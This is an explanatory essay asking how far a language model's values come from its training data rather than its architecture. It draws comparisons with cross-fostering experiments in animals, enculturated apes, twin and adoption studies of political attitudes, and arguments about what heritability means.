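# How much of a language model's values come from its training culture rather than its architecture

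## What does it mean for a model's values to come from its training or its architecture?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a huge collection of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When people ask one of them about child-rearing, punishment or the duties of the rich, its answers favor some views over others, and researchers call a stable pattern of this kind one of the model's values.

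A model's values could come mostly from its training culture, meaning all the text, examples and feedback it learns from, or mostly from its architecture, meaning how the network's parts connect and how it processes a sequence. Training culture is like an upbringing, and the experiments that try to separate it from architecture resemble cross-fostering, in which biologists give young animals to foster parents of another family, strain or species.

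### How a language model is made

Designers choose the architecture before training begins. Most leading models use the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words). A mechanism called attention then lets each token gather information from the others, giving more weight to those the network scores as more relevant. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the example of the word "bank", where a nearby "river" shows that it doesn't mean a financial institution. The main rival design, the state-space model, keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Mamba is the best-known example.

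Before training, a network of either design contains no learned information. A random-number generator sets the starting values of its weights, or parameters, which are the strengths of its connections. A single number, the seed, determines those starting values and the other random choices in the training run, such as the order of the data.

Pretraining comes next and is the longest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in its corpus, the text that the developers have assembled, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stretch on selected text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. Any leanings it has come from its architecture, corpus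 and seed together.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on preferences or rewards to make the favoured kind of answer more likely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists one current model's training stages, in order, as pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

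Post-training can use far less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 units of computation, while the two post-training steps that produced its assistant version, InstructGPT, took about 65 in total, less than 2% as much. The example answers and rankings used in those steps came from about 40 people, most of them English speakers. Training culture therefore has two very different sources, the writing of millions of strangers and the judgements of a small group the developer hired.

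### What counts as a value, and how researchers measure it

Here, a model's values are the stable patterns in what it endorses, prefers or chooses. The word implies nothing about feelings. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) infers values from observable behaviour and treats them as probabilities, because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. "70% agreement" means the model agrees in about 70 of 100 tries.

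The easiest way to measure a model's values is to give it a survey written for people. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the respondent reads short descriptions of people and rates how similar each person is to them. The ratings show how much weight the respondent gives to each of ten values, including security, benevolence and power, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed as nearly universal. Survey results are sensitive to how the model is tested. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave models questions from the World Values Survey in three languages. How closely the models appeared to match human respondents depended on whether they reasoned before answering, and on whether the researcher used the single most probable answer or sampled many answers.

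Forced choices make it harder for a model to avoid taking a side. *GYROval* (2026) describes one such test, LitmusValues, in which the model reads a dilemma and must reply with only "Action 1" or "Action 2". Each action stands for certain values, so every reply counts as a win for some values over others. A chess-style rating system then uses these wins to rank 16 classes of value.

The values a model reports on a questionnaire usually differ from those it expresses when responding to realistic situations. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 situations from people seeking advice on Reddit and offered ten models four courses of action for each, every one tied to a different Schwartz value. The models' choices correlated with their own questionnaire profiles at only 0.32. The figure for 47 human participants was 0.41, so people show a similar gap. *Human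 Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that eight open models assigned to various value-laden replies to real user queries. Two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire agreed with each other at 0.74, but with these probabilities at only 0.31 and 0.28. Part of the reason seems to be that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, since the models' answers became less consistent when the researchers disguised the items.

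Much of the evidence on architecture and corpus comes from base models, whose values are also hard to measure from their answers. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found that models early in training often failed to give any valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even when shown five worked examples. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the values base models express in short answers correlate very weakly with those in their long answers. Researchers therefore often use the probabilities that a model assigns to prewritten sentences instead of its answers.

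The stereotype tests CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet compare the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences. In one pair, from the version that Yahia and colleagues use, one sentence describes Italy as "full of lazy people" and the other describes it as full of diligent people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, and 50% means no overall preference.

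Such a score is an imperfect proxy for values. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) show how badly a single pair can mislead. They took a base model from Meta's Llama family and computed the average log-probability per token of "are good at math" after "Boys" (−3.15) and after "Girls" (−2.82). Numbers nearer zero mean higher probability, so the model seems to associate mathematical talent with girls, by a difference of 0.33. But "are bad at math" also scores higher after "Girls" (−2.78) than after "Boys" (−3.26), a difference of 0.48. Both phrases are more probable after "Girls", but the difference is 0.15 larger for "bad" than for "good". This reverses the first result, because "good" rather than "bad" is now associated with boys. They found such contradictions in 17 to 30% of the stereotypes they tested.

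Even a repaired score measures prediction, and a model can predict a sentence without endorsing it. A model trained on Victorian novels will predict that a fictional father demands obedience because fathers in those novels do. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores track how often the relevant words occur together in the model's own corpus. This helps explain where the scores come from, but it also means that a measure based on word prediction is probably biased towards the corpus as the source of a model's values. Evidence from choices and free-form answers deserves more weight where it exists.

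### Why "how much" needs a comparison

If a model agrees 70% of the time that obedience is a child's chief virtue, those 70 points can't be divided between the text and the transformer. The result depends on both, since the network's weights are random until it is trained and the text can't produce answers without a network. Yahia and colleagues found no link between stereotype scores and corpus in untrained networks; the link became reliable from about the 2,000th step of training.

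In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's share by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick can't tell us how much of the wall each man built. Genes and environment combine in this second way to produce a person's height, as do architecture and training text to produce a model's answers.

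A difference between two individuals, however, can be traced to genes, environment or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry imagines two students, one 6′2″ and the other 4′2″, and a clone of each raised in the other student's home. If the clones grow to the same heights as their originals, genes explain the difference. If each clone grows to the other student's height, the homes explain it. If both clones reach 5′8″, genes and homes both contributed.

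With models, researchers don't have to imagine the cloning, because they can train each architecture on each corpus. Statisticians call this a factorial design because it tests every combination of the factors. The invented figures below give the rate at which four models agree that obedience is a child's most important virtue.

| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 70% | 30% |
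| Architecture B | 66% | 28% |

Moving from new text to old raises agreement by 40 points in architecture A and by 38 in architecture B. The average, 39 points, is the main effect of the corpus. Moving from B to A adds 4 points on old text and 2 on new, so the main effect of architecture is 3 points. The two corpus differences, 40 and 38, are not quite equal, and the gap of 2 points between them is the interaction: the part of the result that arises because the effect of one factor depends on the other. (The subtraction that rescued the boys-and-girls example has the same form.)

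If we keep both architectures but replace the two corpora with two scrapes of today's web, architecture A gives 31% and 30%, and architecture B gives 28% and 27%. The corpus effect shrinks to 1 point, the architecture effect stays at 3 points, and the interaction is zero.

The architectures are the same in both comparisons, but their share of the difference has gone from negligible to dominant. The change looks even larger in an analysis of variance, the standard tool for dividing up such differences, because it works with squares. In the first table, the squared parts for corpus, architecture and interaction are 39², 3² and 1² (the tool's convention is to use half the interaction), so the corpus accounts for 99% of the variation and architecture for less than 1%. With the two web scrapes, the squared parts for corpus and architecture are 1² and 3², so architecture accounts for 90%.

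Lewontin calls this kind of analysis "local" because the result holds only for the particular mix of genotypes and environments in the sample. He also warns that a large genetic share doesn't mean a trait resists change. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1.0, so that genes account for all the variation in a population, one simple change in the environment can transform it. Similarly, architecture accounts for 90% of the variation when the invented models are trained on web scrapes, but training on old text would still move either model by nearly 40 points.

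The range of architectures matters just as much. Suppose we replace B with C, also hypothetical, which learns nothing from text and agrees 50% of the time whatever its corpus. If A keeps its original rates of 70% on old text and 30% on new, the corpus effect is now 20 points. The architecture effect is zero, because A is 20 points above C on old text and 20 below it on new. The difference between A and C appears only in the interaction, which is 40 points. Someone who read only the main effects would conclude that architecture was irrelevant, even though it determines whether the corpus has any effect.

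The word "interaction" also has a second sense, which has caused trouble in biology for decades. *R. A. Fisher, Lancelot Hogben, and the origin(s) of genotype-environment interaction* (2008) separates a statistical concept, which concerns variation across a population, from a developmental one, which concerns how an organism comes to be as it is. The zero interaction between the web scrapes is statistical. It means that the differences add up, not that network and text acted independently inside any one model.

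It is easy to overlook how narrow a range of architectures a study compares. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the design and training data of 92 open base models to predict their scores on tests of ability. Apart from size, architectural choices had only minor effects. But the study included only transformers that generate text from left to right, and left out state-space models and other designs. It therefore shows only that closely related designs differ little in ability, and it did not measure values.

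### Factors that belong to neither side

Four other things can make two models differ, and a comparison that lets them vary will book their effects to the wrong account.

The random seed is the clearest example. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of one small model that differed only in seed, and their overall CrowS-Pairs scores spread over 3.94 points. An architecture effect of 3 points, like the invented one above, could therefore be due to chance if each cell of the table came from a single training run.

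A model's size is its number of weights. Engineers can build the same design small or large, so it makes sense to treat size separately from architecture. Size may well affect values. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that larger models within a series generally come closer to desirable human values, though this pattern doesn't hold across models from different periods or with different training.

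The tokenizer is hard to classify as part of either training or architecture, because developers fix it before training, as they do the architecture, but usually derive it from a sample of text. *TokSuite* (2025) isolates its influence by comparing 14 models with the same starting weights, architecture and data but different tokenizers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models and 54 tokenizers, and finds that the choice of tokenizer affected how well the models predicted text in every language, most of all in languages with little training data. These prediction scores don't show whether the tokenizer also affects values.

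The last item is the training objective, the task that the algorithm rewards. Most current language models learn to predict the next token, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also lists masked prediction, in which the model fills in blanks, and denoising, in which it restores damaged text. The same network could learn from the same corpus under any of these objectives.

The company that designs a commercial model's network usually also picks the corpus, the tokenizer and the people who give feedback, so these factors vary together and their effects are hard to separate. Geneticists face the same problem when plants with genes for large growth also root in the richest soil, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most developers who release their weights disclose little or only part of their corpora and training recipes, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*.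 Comparisons that vary one factor at a time therefore come mainly from models that researchers train for the purpose, which are usually far smaller than the ones the public uses.

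## What do animals take on from foster parents of another group or species?

Young animals usually get their genes and their upbringing from the same parents, so a resemblance between parent and offspring could come from either. Cross-fostering separates the two, so biologists can check whether the young take after their birth parents or their foster parents. Which parents they take after depends on the behaviour. Male goats raised by ewes later court sheep, but they climb and call like other goats.

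### How a swap separates genes from upbringing

Some western bluebirds help at nests that aren't their own. One analysis of a wild population, in which young were not swapped between nests, put the heritability of this habit at 0.76. Danchin, Pujol and Wagner (2013) point out in *The Double Pedigree* that the analysis could not rule out copying. Related birds have usually grown up around the same helpers, so a habit that young birds copy from their parents would look genetic.

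They propose a design, the double pedigree, that pulls the two kinds of descent apart. For a bird species with two song dialects, it would work like this:

1. The researchers confirm that the behaviour differs between the two groups and persists over generations.
2. As early as possible, ideally while the young are still in the egg, they move half of each brood to nests in the other dialect area and leave the other half at home.
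3. They move some young to new nests within the same dialect area, and take others out for a while before returning them to their own nest. These controls show whether adoption or handling alone alters the song.
4. Once the birds have grown up, the researchers record their songs and draw two family trees, one for genetic descent and one for cultural descent, meaning who learned from whom.

In an undisturbed population the two trees are practically identical, so statistics can't separate their effects. After the swap, genetic siblings in different dialect areas grow up in different cultures, and each shares a culture with foster siblings born to other parents. Comparing their songs is like comparing the heights of the two students and their swapped clones.

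To use all the birds at once, the researchers turn each tree into a table with an entry for every pair. The genetic entry is twice the probability that two copies of the same gene, one drawn at random from each bird, descend from a single ancestral copy. For full siblings that probability is normally a quarter, so their entry is a half. The cultural entry measures how much of their cultural ancestry the two birds share. A statistical model then divides the total variance in song into six parts: genetic, cultural, maternal, shared brood, environmental and unexplained. The cultural part divided by the total gives a cultural counterpart to heritability. The same model can test for an interaction between genes and culture, as in the invented tables for architectures and corpora.

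Danchin and colleagues describe a plan, and the experiments below carry out only parts of it. Even the full plan has a weakness, because a swap after birth cannot undo everything that happened before it. Zutshi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Early life adoption shows rearing environment supersedes transgenerational effects of paternal stress*, measured how much those earlier events can matter in rats. They exposed some young males to frightening experiences such as the smell of a predator, which makes male rats more aggressive towards their partners in adulthood. Each male then lived with a female and left before she gave birth. On the pups' first day, the team swapped four from each litter between females that had lived with stressed males and females that had lived with ordinary ones. This produced four groups of eight male offspring.

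As juveniles, the young rats played more aggressively if either their birth mother or their foster mother had lived with a stressed male. By adulthood, only the foster mother affected aggression. Males reared by a mother who had lived with a stressed male were more aggressive towards female partners and intruders. Both mothers still influenced their interest in approaching an unfamiliar young rat. The fathers originally differed because of the experimenters' treatment, not breeding, so the influence from before birth was probably something other than ordinary genetic inheritance. Swapping mothers alone can't separate genetic inheritance from other influences before birth. Danchin and colleagues suggest testing for effects in the womb with embryo transfer, which veterinarians already use in horses.

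Foster parents may also treat a stranger's young differently from their own. Zutshi and colleagues rolled all the pups in bedding and sprinkled them with sawdust so that the mothers could not easily pick out the newcomers. Another precaution is to compare kinds of adoption. Umemura, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired Maternal Behavior in Usp46 Mutant Mice*, used ordinary mice and a mutant line whose females make poor mothers. Some pups of each line stayed with their own mother, some went to another mother of the same line, and some to a mother of the other line. If only the last group changes, adoption itself can't be the cause.

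### When the young take after the foster mother

Some rat mothers lick and groom their pups far more than others do, and their daughters tend to mother in the same way. This looks like a genetic trait. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* describes how the neuroscientist Michael Meaney and a colleague ranked mothers by how often they licked and groomed their pups, calling those above the average high-rate and the rest low-rate. They then moved two pups from one litter to the litter of a high-rate mother, and two more from the same litter to that of a low-rate mother.

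Daughters raised by foster mothers took on the foster mother's style of mothering. According to *Building an Asymmetrical Brain*, daughters of high-licking mothers raised by low-licking ones licked their own pups little, and daughters of low-licking mothers raised by high-licking ones licked theirs a lot. Licking affects the chemical marks on an estrogen receptor gene in the pup's brain, which affects how many of these receptors the brain makes. More receptors lead the pup to lick more when she becomes a mother herself. A trait can therefore pass from mother to daughter for generations without any genetic difference between the families.

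The same kind of swap affected learning ability in only one direction. Kendrick (2002) reports in the lecture *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* that pups of less attentive mothers learned better if an attentive mother raised them, but pups of attentive mothers learned no worse if a less attentive mother raised them. The foster mother's effect therefore depended on the birth mother, which is an interaction. An experimenter who had moved pups in only one direction would have concluded either that upbringing was decisive or that it was irrelevant.

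There is similar but weaker evidence for boldness in bats. Harten, Gonceer and colleagues (2021), in *Urban bat pups take after their mothers*, tested 86 young Egyptian fruit bats, 61 from city colonies and 25 from rural ones, before any of them had been outdoors on its own. Each bat spent a night alone in a room with six boxes of fruit on the floor. On average, city pups entered a box after 62% of their landings and rural pups after 41%.

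The team had moved 11 of the pups between city and rural mothers in their first three weeks. Rural pups with city foster mothers took more risks than rural pups that had stayed with their own mothers. City pups with rural foster mothers took fewer risks than city pups that had stayed with their own, but this difference was not statistically significant. The fostered pups' risk-taking correlated with that of their foster mothers at 0.65 and with that of their birth mothers at −0.59, though the second correlation was based on only seven pairs and was not significant. The negative sign makes sense because every swap was between city and country, so a pup that came to resemble its foster mother's colony was likely to differ from its birth mother's.

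Learning may have played little part, since pups had few chances to watch their mothers take risks. Harten and colleagues suspect that the milk had an effect. City mothers' milk contained more of the stress hormone cortisol than rural mothers' milk (132 nanograms per millilitre against 92), but the difference was significant only after the team excluded one rural mother with an extreme value. Cross-fostering shows that something after the transfer mattered, but it doesn't distinguish learning from the effects of milk or licking.

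The clearest case of influence through company comes from monkeys that lived with peers of another species rather than foster parents. Rhesus macaques are quarrelsome and rarely make up after a fight, while stumptail macaques make up readily, often by holding each other's hips. De Waal and Johanowicz (1993), in *Modification of reconciliation behavior through social experience*, housed juveniles of the two species together for five months and then observed the rhesus monkeys among their own kind. The share of fights that the rhesus monkeys reconciled had tripled. The change emerged gradually while the species lived together and lasted after the stumptails had gone. Control monkeys of the same age and sex went through the same procedure without meeting a stumptail. Grooming and aggression both declined over time, so the rhesus monkeys had not just become more active with one another.

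These monkeys were already juveniles when the experiment began, so the habit doesn't have to start at birth. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* (de Waal, 2004), which retells the experiment, adds that the stumptails dominated the mixed groups and that physical aggression there was rare. The rhesus monkeys may therefore have copied the stumptails or grown more conciliatory because they lived for months in a calm group, and the experiment doesn't show which.

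De Waal also reports a natural case among olive baboons in Kenya, which Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share studied. An accident killed the most aggressive males of one troop, and fighting fell sharply. Male baboons change troops after puberty, so over the next decade newcomers replaced every male, yet the troop stayed less aggressive than its neighbours. The social style outlasted the individuals who began it, but nobody assigned the newcomers to troops, and how they took on the style is unclear. The females, which stay in the troop all their lives, may have encouraged it by responding better to gentler males.

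### When the behaviour stays with the birth parents

Swapping newborn sheep and goats between mothers produced both outcomes in the same animals. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep. There were 21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. All of them lived in mixed flocks, so they could watch and play with members of their own species from the start. Some also grew up with a sibling of their own species. The controls were sheep and goats raised by mothers of their own species, also in mixed flocks. This design separates the mother's influence from the flock's, which most fostering experiments do not.

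Goats normally play and groom themselves much more than sheep do. Lambs raised by goat mothers played and groomed themselves more than other lambs, and kids raised by sheep mothers did so less than other kids. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that fostering did not change aggression, browsing, climbing or calls. The fostered lambs climbed and browsed like sheep, even though their mothers and the other goats around them had climbed and browsed like goats since the lambs were born.

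The effect on mating was much larger. When the males matured, Kendrick and colleagues let them choose between tethered sheep and goats, and the males almost always went to females of their foster mother's species. Having a brother or sister of their own species made no difference. The controls, which had also known both species all their lives, chose only their own. The fostered females' preferences shifted less, and they ended up choosing the two species about equally.

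The researchers then kept the fostered animals with only their own species for three years. The males' preferences hardly changed, while the females switched to mating exclusively with their own species within one or two years. Kendrick found no sign that the foster mothers had treated sons and daughters differently. Castrating males within two days of birth slightly reduced their social preference for the foster species, but after a short course of testosterone they chose mates just as intact males did. Sex hormones acting on the brain before or soon after birth probably explain the difference between the sexes. If so, something fixed very early determined how strongly the same upbringing affected an animal's preferences and how long the effect lasted.

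Fostering doesn't change some social behaviour at all. Panksepp and Lahvis (2007), in *Social reward among juvenile mice*, measured how rewarding young mice of four inbred strains find company. For ten days they alternated each mouse between a day in a group on one kind of bedding and a day alone on another. They then let the mouse explore an arena with clean bedding of both kinds and no other mice. Three strains spent much longer on the bedding they associated with company. The fourth, BALB, showed hardly any preference. All four strains learned to prefer bedding that they associated with food, so poor learning alone doesn't explain the BALB result.

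Panksepp and Lahvis then swapped whole litters between BALB and B6, the most responsive strain, within 12 hours of birth. The difference stayed with the birth strain, as B6 mice with BALB mothers learned to prefer the bedding linked to company and BALB mice with B6 mothers did not. This part of the study involved 16 mice per strain from three or four litters each, and the analysis left out five BALB mice that barely moved. The result is more convincing because the strains still differed in a second test, where mice of both strains lived together during the ten days and so each had lively and indifferent companions.

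These results don't fit a simple rule in which aggression and diet come from genes and social habits from upbringing, or the reverse. Aggression followed the foster mother in rats but the birth species in sheep and goats. Results in birds are also mixed. Danchin and colleagues cite an experiment that swapped eggs between blue tits and great tits, in which the young mostly foraged like their foster parents. Harten and colleagues cite zebra finches that were closer to their foster parents in readiness to explore, but also Alpine swifts that responded to predators like their genetic parents.

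Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of animals. Meaney's rats differed in how their mothers behaved, and the bats in where their colonies lived. The experimenters did not set out to compare distinct breeds in either case. Panksepp and Lahvis swapped two inbred strains, chosen as the most and least responsive of four. The effects of inheritance are more likely to show when animals differ more genetically, just as the effects of architecture would be when models differ more in architecture. Yet the sheep and goats, which were the furthest apart genetically, still took on their foster species' preference in mates.

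The same upbringing can also affect one strain more than another. Schmauss, Lee-McDermott and Medina (2014), in *Trans-generational Effects of Early Life Stress*, studied mice of a stress-prone strain that had been separated from their mothers in infancy. The females passed emotional and cognitive problems on to their young. Cross-fostering showed that the mothers' behaviour triggered this transmission, but that its effect depended on the pups' genetic background.

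### Apes raised by people

Moving a young ape into a human family tests a far larger difference in upbringing. An ape raised this way acquires some of the habits, skills and norms of a human group, which biologists call enculturation. The early cases were single animals in private homes. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their slightly older son, Donald. Gua learned to use a cup and spoon, and at first responded to more spoken requests than Donald did, but she never spoke. Donald began to copy the bark Gua gave at the sight of food.

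Keith and Catherine Hayes went further in the late 1940s with Viki, a chimpanzee they raised from infancy and trained to talk. After years of training, she could produce about four words, including "mama" and "cup", in a hoarse whisper. In 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to another young chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned roughly 130 signs. Maurice and Jane Temerlin raised a chimpanzee named Lucy in their home, with almost no contact with other apes. They reported that when she matured, she was sexually attracted to men and not to chimpanzees. That would fit the findings on sheep and goats, but it is one family's description of one animal.

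As an infant, the bonobo Kanzi picked up symbols without any lessons of his own, by watching researchers train his mother to use a keyboard on which each symbol stood for an English word. *Great ape enculturation studies* (Berio and Moore, 2023) reviews his later abilities. His keyboard had around 450 symbols, and he used 30 or 40 of them on a typical day. He reportedly understood spoken English about as well as a child of two and a half. He also responded differently to "put the tomato in the oil" and "put some oil in the tomato", which contain nearly the same words in a different order.

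The best-known comparison of apes with different upbringings is a study of imitation, *Imitative learning of actions on objects by children, chimpanzees, and enculturated chimpanzees* (Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Kruger, 1993). It tested three enculturated chimpanzees, three chimpanzees that had grown up mostly with their mothers, eight children of 18 months and eight of 30 months. Each subject received 16 unfamiliar objects over two days. The experimenters first let the subject handle each object freely, and later excluded any action the subject had already produced unprompted. For 12 of the objects, a person then demonstrated a simple action and a more complex one, and told the subject to "Do what I do". For the other four, the subject had to wait 48 hours after a demonstration before trying. The researchers scored whether the subject achieved the same result and whether it used the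 same method.

On the immediate trials, the enculturated chimpanzees imitated about as well as the children, and both groups did much better than the mother-reared chimpanzees. After the delay, the enculturated chimpanzees did better than every other group, including the older children. Tomasello and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees need a human-like social environment to develop human-like imitation, and that humans may need one too.

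Six chimpanzees are a small sample for such a large claim. With three in each group, one unusually gifted or uncooperative animal could shift the result considerably, and no one had randomly assigned the apes to their upbringings. The University of Sussex's *Revealing animal strengths* also lists comparing young humans with older apes as a bad practice. Age differences affect the evidence that enculturated apes matched children more than the evidence that the two groups of apes differed.

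It is also unclear what had changed in the enculturated apes. Life with people may have led them to understand what a demonstrator is trying to do. But they would also have become used to handling human objects, watching human hands and being rewarded for joining in, and any of these could raise an imitation score without a new kind of understanding. The baseline period controls for actions the ape would have performed anyway, but not for differences in attention.

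Berio and Moore are more favourable to this research than most, but they still list good reasons for distrust. Some researchers exaggerated their apes' abilities or relied on anecdotes that no one else could check. A 2011 video appeared to show the gorilla Koko reading handwritten plans for enlarging her family, though there is no credible evidence that she could do this. *Culture prefigures cognition in pan/homo bonobos* (2005), however, argues that researchers who live with apes in a shared culture are better placed to discover what they can do than those who run standard tests. Researchers who live with apes may well notice more, but outsiders cannot separate an ape's ability from a devoted companion's interpretation of it, so Kanzi's controlled tests are stronger evidence than the stories. New evidence will be scarce, since most people in the field now consider it unethical to raise apes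 this way, and by 2017 there seemed to be no scientifically funded project left.

### What the learner is able to take up

Even the largest changes in these experiments were close to what the animals could already do. Rhesus monkeys already reconcile occasionally, and five months of living with stumptails made them do it more often. Sheep already groom and play, and they choose mates partly by face. Kendrick found that fostered animals preferred photographs of faces from the foster species, so upbringing seems to have changed which faces attracted them, while the process of attraction stayed the same. The lambs showed no comparable change in climbing, although they had ample opportunity to learn it.

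Kanzi's language had a similar limit. He combined symbols, or a symbol and a pointing gesture, into requests such as "Kanzi, ball", but nothing he produced showed grammatical structure. He understood much more than he could express, but he still struggled with requests like "fetch the tomato and the oil", a form that young children find hard at first and then master.

Berio and Moore argue that when apes fail to acquire something human infants acquire in a comparable environment, the failure may point to a biological difference. This inference is sound only if the environment really was comparable and the teaching suited the animal. Viki's four words looked like evidence that chimpanzees could not learn to use words, but Washoe's signs showed that much of Viki's difficulty lay in producing speech. A single failure therefore shows only that one kind of teaching did not work. A limit in the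 learner becomes the most likely explanation after several different kinds of teaching have failed. Grammar is a stronger candidate for such a limit than vocabulary, because apes did not gain clear command of it with either signs or keyboards.

Success is easier to interpret than failure. If a chimpanzee imitates after a human upbringing, a change in upbringing could in principle explain how imitation arose in our ancestors, without any new genes. But humans may still have evolved to learn imitation more readily, picking up from ordinary family life what an ape acquires only with far more help. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Cecilia Heyes disagree about where human imitation comes from. Tomasello now holds that humans have a biological adaptation for it, despite the 1993 result. Heyes thinks infants learn to imitate through experiences such as seeing adults copy them. Enculturated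 apes make Heyes's view more plausible but don't settle the dispute.

Teaching can sometimes help an animal get around a limit that teaching can't remove. Sally Boysen and colleagues taught a chimpanzee called Sheba to match numerals to quantities of sweets. After two and a half years, Sheba could use numerals to report how many oranges were hidden around a room, without specific training for that task. In another experiment, chimpanzees received whichever amount of food they did *not* choose, so they did best by picking the smaller one. They found this very hard with the food in front of them, but succeeded when numerals stood in for the food.

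## Is an architecture to a model what a genome is to a person?

Psychologists can't swap children between families as biologists swap pups, so they study twins, adopted children and the children of immigrants. They have found that both genes and upbringing affect people's political and religious values. This finding may not carry over to models, with architecture in place of the genome. A genome gives a child hunger, fear and a need for company, which steer what the child comes to want, but a transformer's design includes no such drives.

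### Political values in twins, adoptees and immigrants' children

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If growing up together makes both kinds of twin equally alike, any extra resemblance between identical twins must be genetic. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier German study of authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. After correction for measurement error, the scores of identical twins correlated at 0.88 and those of fraternal twins at 0.60. The difference, 0.28, is half the genetic effect, so genes account for about 56% of the variation. Shared upbringing accounts for the rest of the 0.88, about 32%, and experiences that differ between twins account for the remaining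 12%.

This simple calculation goes wrong when people marry partners who think like them. In the earlier study, mothers' and fathers' scores correlated at 0.45. Fraternal twins with like-minded parents share more than half of the relevant genes, so the calculation overestimates the home's effect and underestimates the genes' effect.

Kandler and colleagues dealt with this by adding parents and other siblings. They analysed 1,440 German families, with 1,198 complete pairs of twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Each person rated four statements about authoritarianism, including one that obedience, discipline and virtue are the keys to a good life. They also rated four statements about social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others.

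Genes accounted for a similar share of the variation in authoritarianism and social dominance. Parents also influenced authoritarianism beyond the genes they passed on, but the study found no such influence on social dominance. Experiences unique to each person explained 37% of the variation in social dominance and 14% in authoritarianism. These figures are corrected for measurement error, which matters because scales this short are unreliable.

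A further 17% of the variation in authoritarianism came from an overlap between genes and home. Authoritarian parents pass on genes that incline a child towards obedience, and they also tend to demand obedience at home.

Adoption separates the two influences more directly, as cross-fostering does in animals. In *Parent contributions to the development of political attitudes*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, both parents influenced their children genetically and, separately, through upbringing. They found the largest genetic effects for religiousness and social liberalism, and the largest effects of upbringing for political orientation and egalitarianism. The children were over 30 by then, so the parents' influence can't have been just the conformity of teenagers living at home.

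Upbringing seems to have the most influence on the labels people adopt. *Heritability: Five Battles* (Byrnes, 2025) cites studies in which the shared home strongly affected which party or religion people identified with, but had little effect on how liberal or conservative they were overall. The second finding fits poorly with the adoption study, so the home's effect on how liberal or conservative people are remains uncertain.

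When a family migrates, its surroundings change, but its children still get both their genes and their home life from their parents. The economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli (2009), in *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility*, studied American-born daughters of immigrants. Women whose families came from countries where more women had jobs tended to work more themselves, and those with roots in high-fertility countries had more children. These patterns remained after accounting for education and the husband's characteristics. The women all lived under American laws and in the American economy, so something that came with the family must have affected their choices. Fernández and Fogli interpret it as culture, though their design, unlike an adoption study, can't rule out genes.

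### What a heritability figure means

*Political Attitude and Fertility* reports that heritability estimates for political attitudes range from 0.30 to 0.64 across twin studies. A heritability of 0.50 means that genetic differences account for half of the variation in political attitudes within a particular population, not for half of any one person's attitudes. Turkheimer warns in *Missing Heritability Revisited* against treating heritability as a biological constant that better studies will measure more precisely.

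Byrnes notes that genes build arms, but the number of arms a person has is only weakly heritable, because almost everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents. He also quotes an opposite example, which Turkheimer takes from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. If a society starved, bullied and neglected red-haired children, genes for red hair would go with low IQ scores, and a heritability study would count the harm as genetic. Heritability estimates therefore include effects that genes have through other people's reactions.

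The example of arms also applies to models. Most leading models are transformers, so all their values could depend on that architecture even if it explains almost none of the differences between models. Similarly, twin studies compare people only with other people, so they can't measure the influence of the genes that everyone shares. Those genes matter most when we compare a person with a machine.

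Twin and adoption studies also cover a narrow range of upbringings, mostly in ordinary homes in one country and one period. No twin study includes a child raised in another century, but researchers can train a model entirely on text from an earlier century. The small effect of the home in these studies may therefore resemble the small effect of swapping one web scrape for another.

### Does a kind upbringing need a human child?

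In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that kind parents would not be enough to make a machine kind. The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a starship captain takes a control lever from an alien ship and installs it in his own, which lets his ship pass through asteroids. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks the effect of loving parents likewise depends on machinery that evolution built into children and that an AI would lack.

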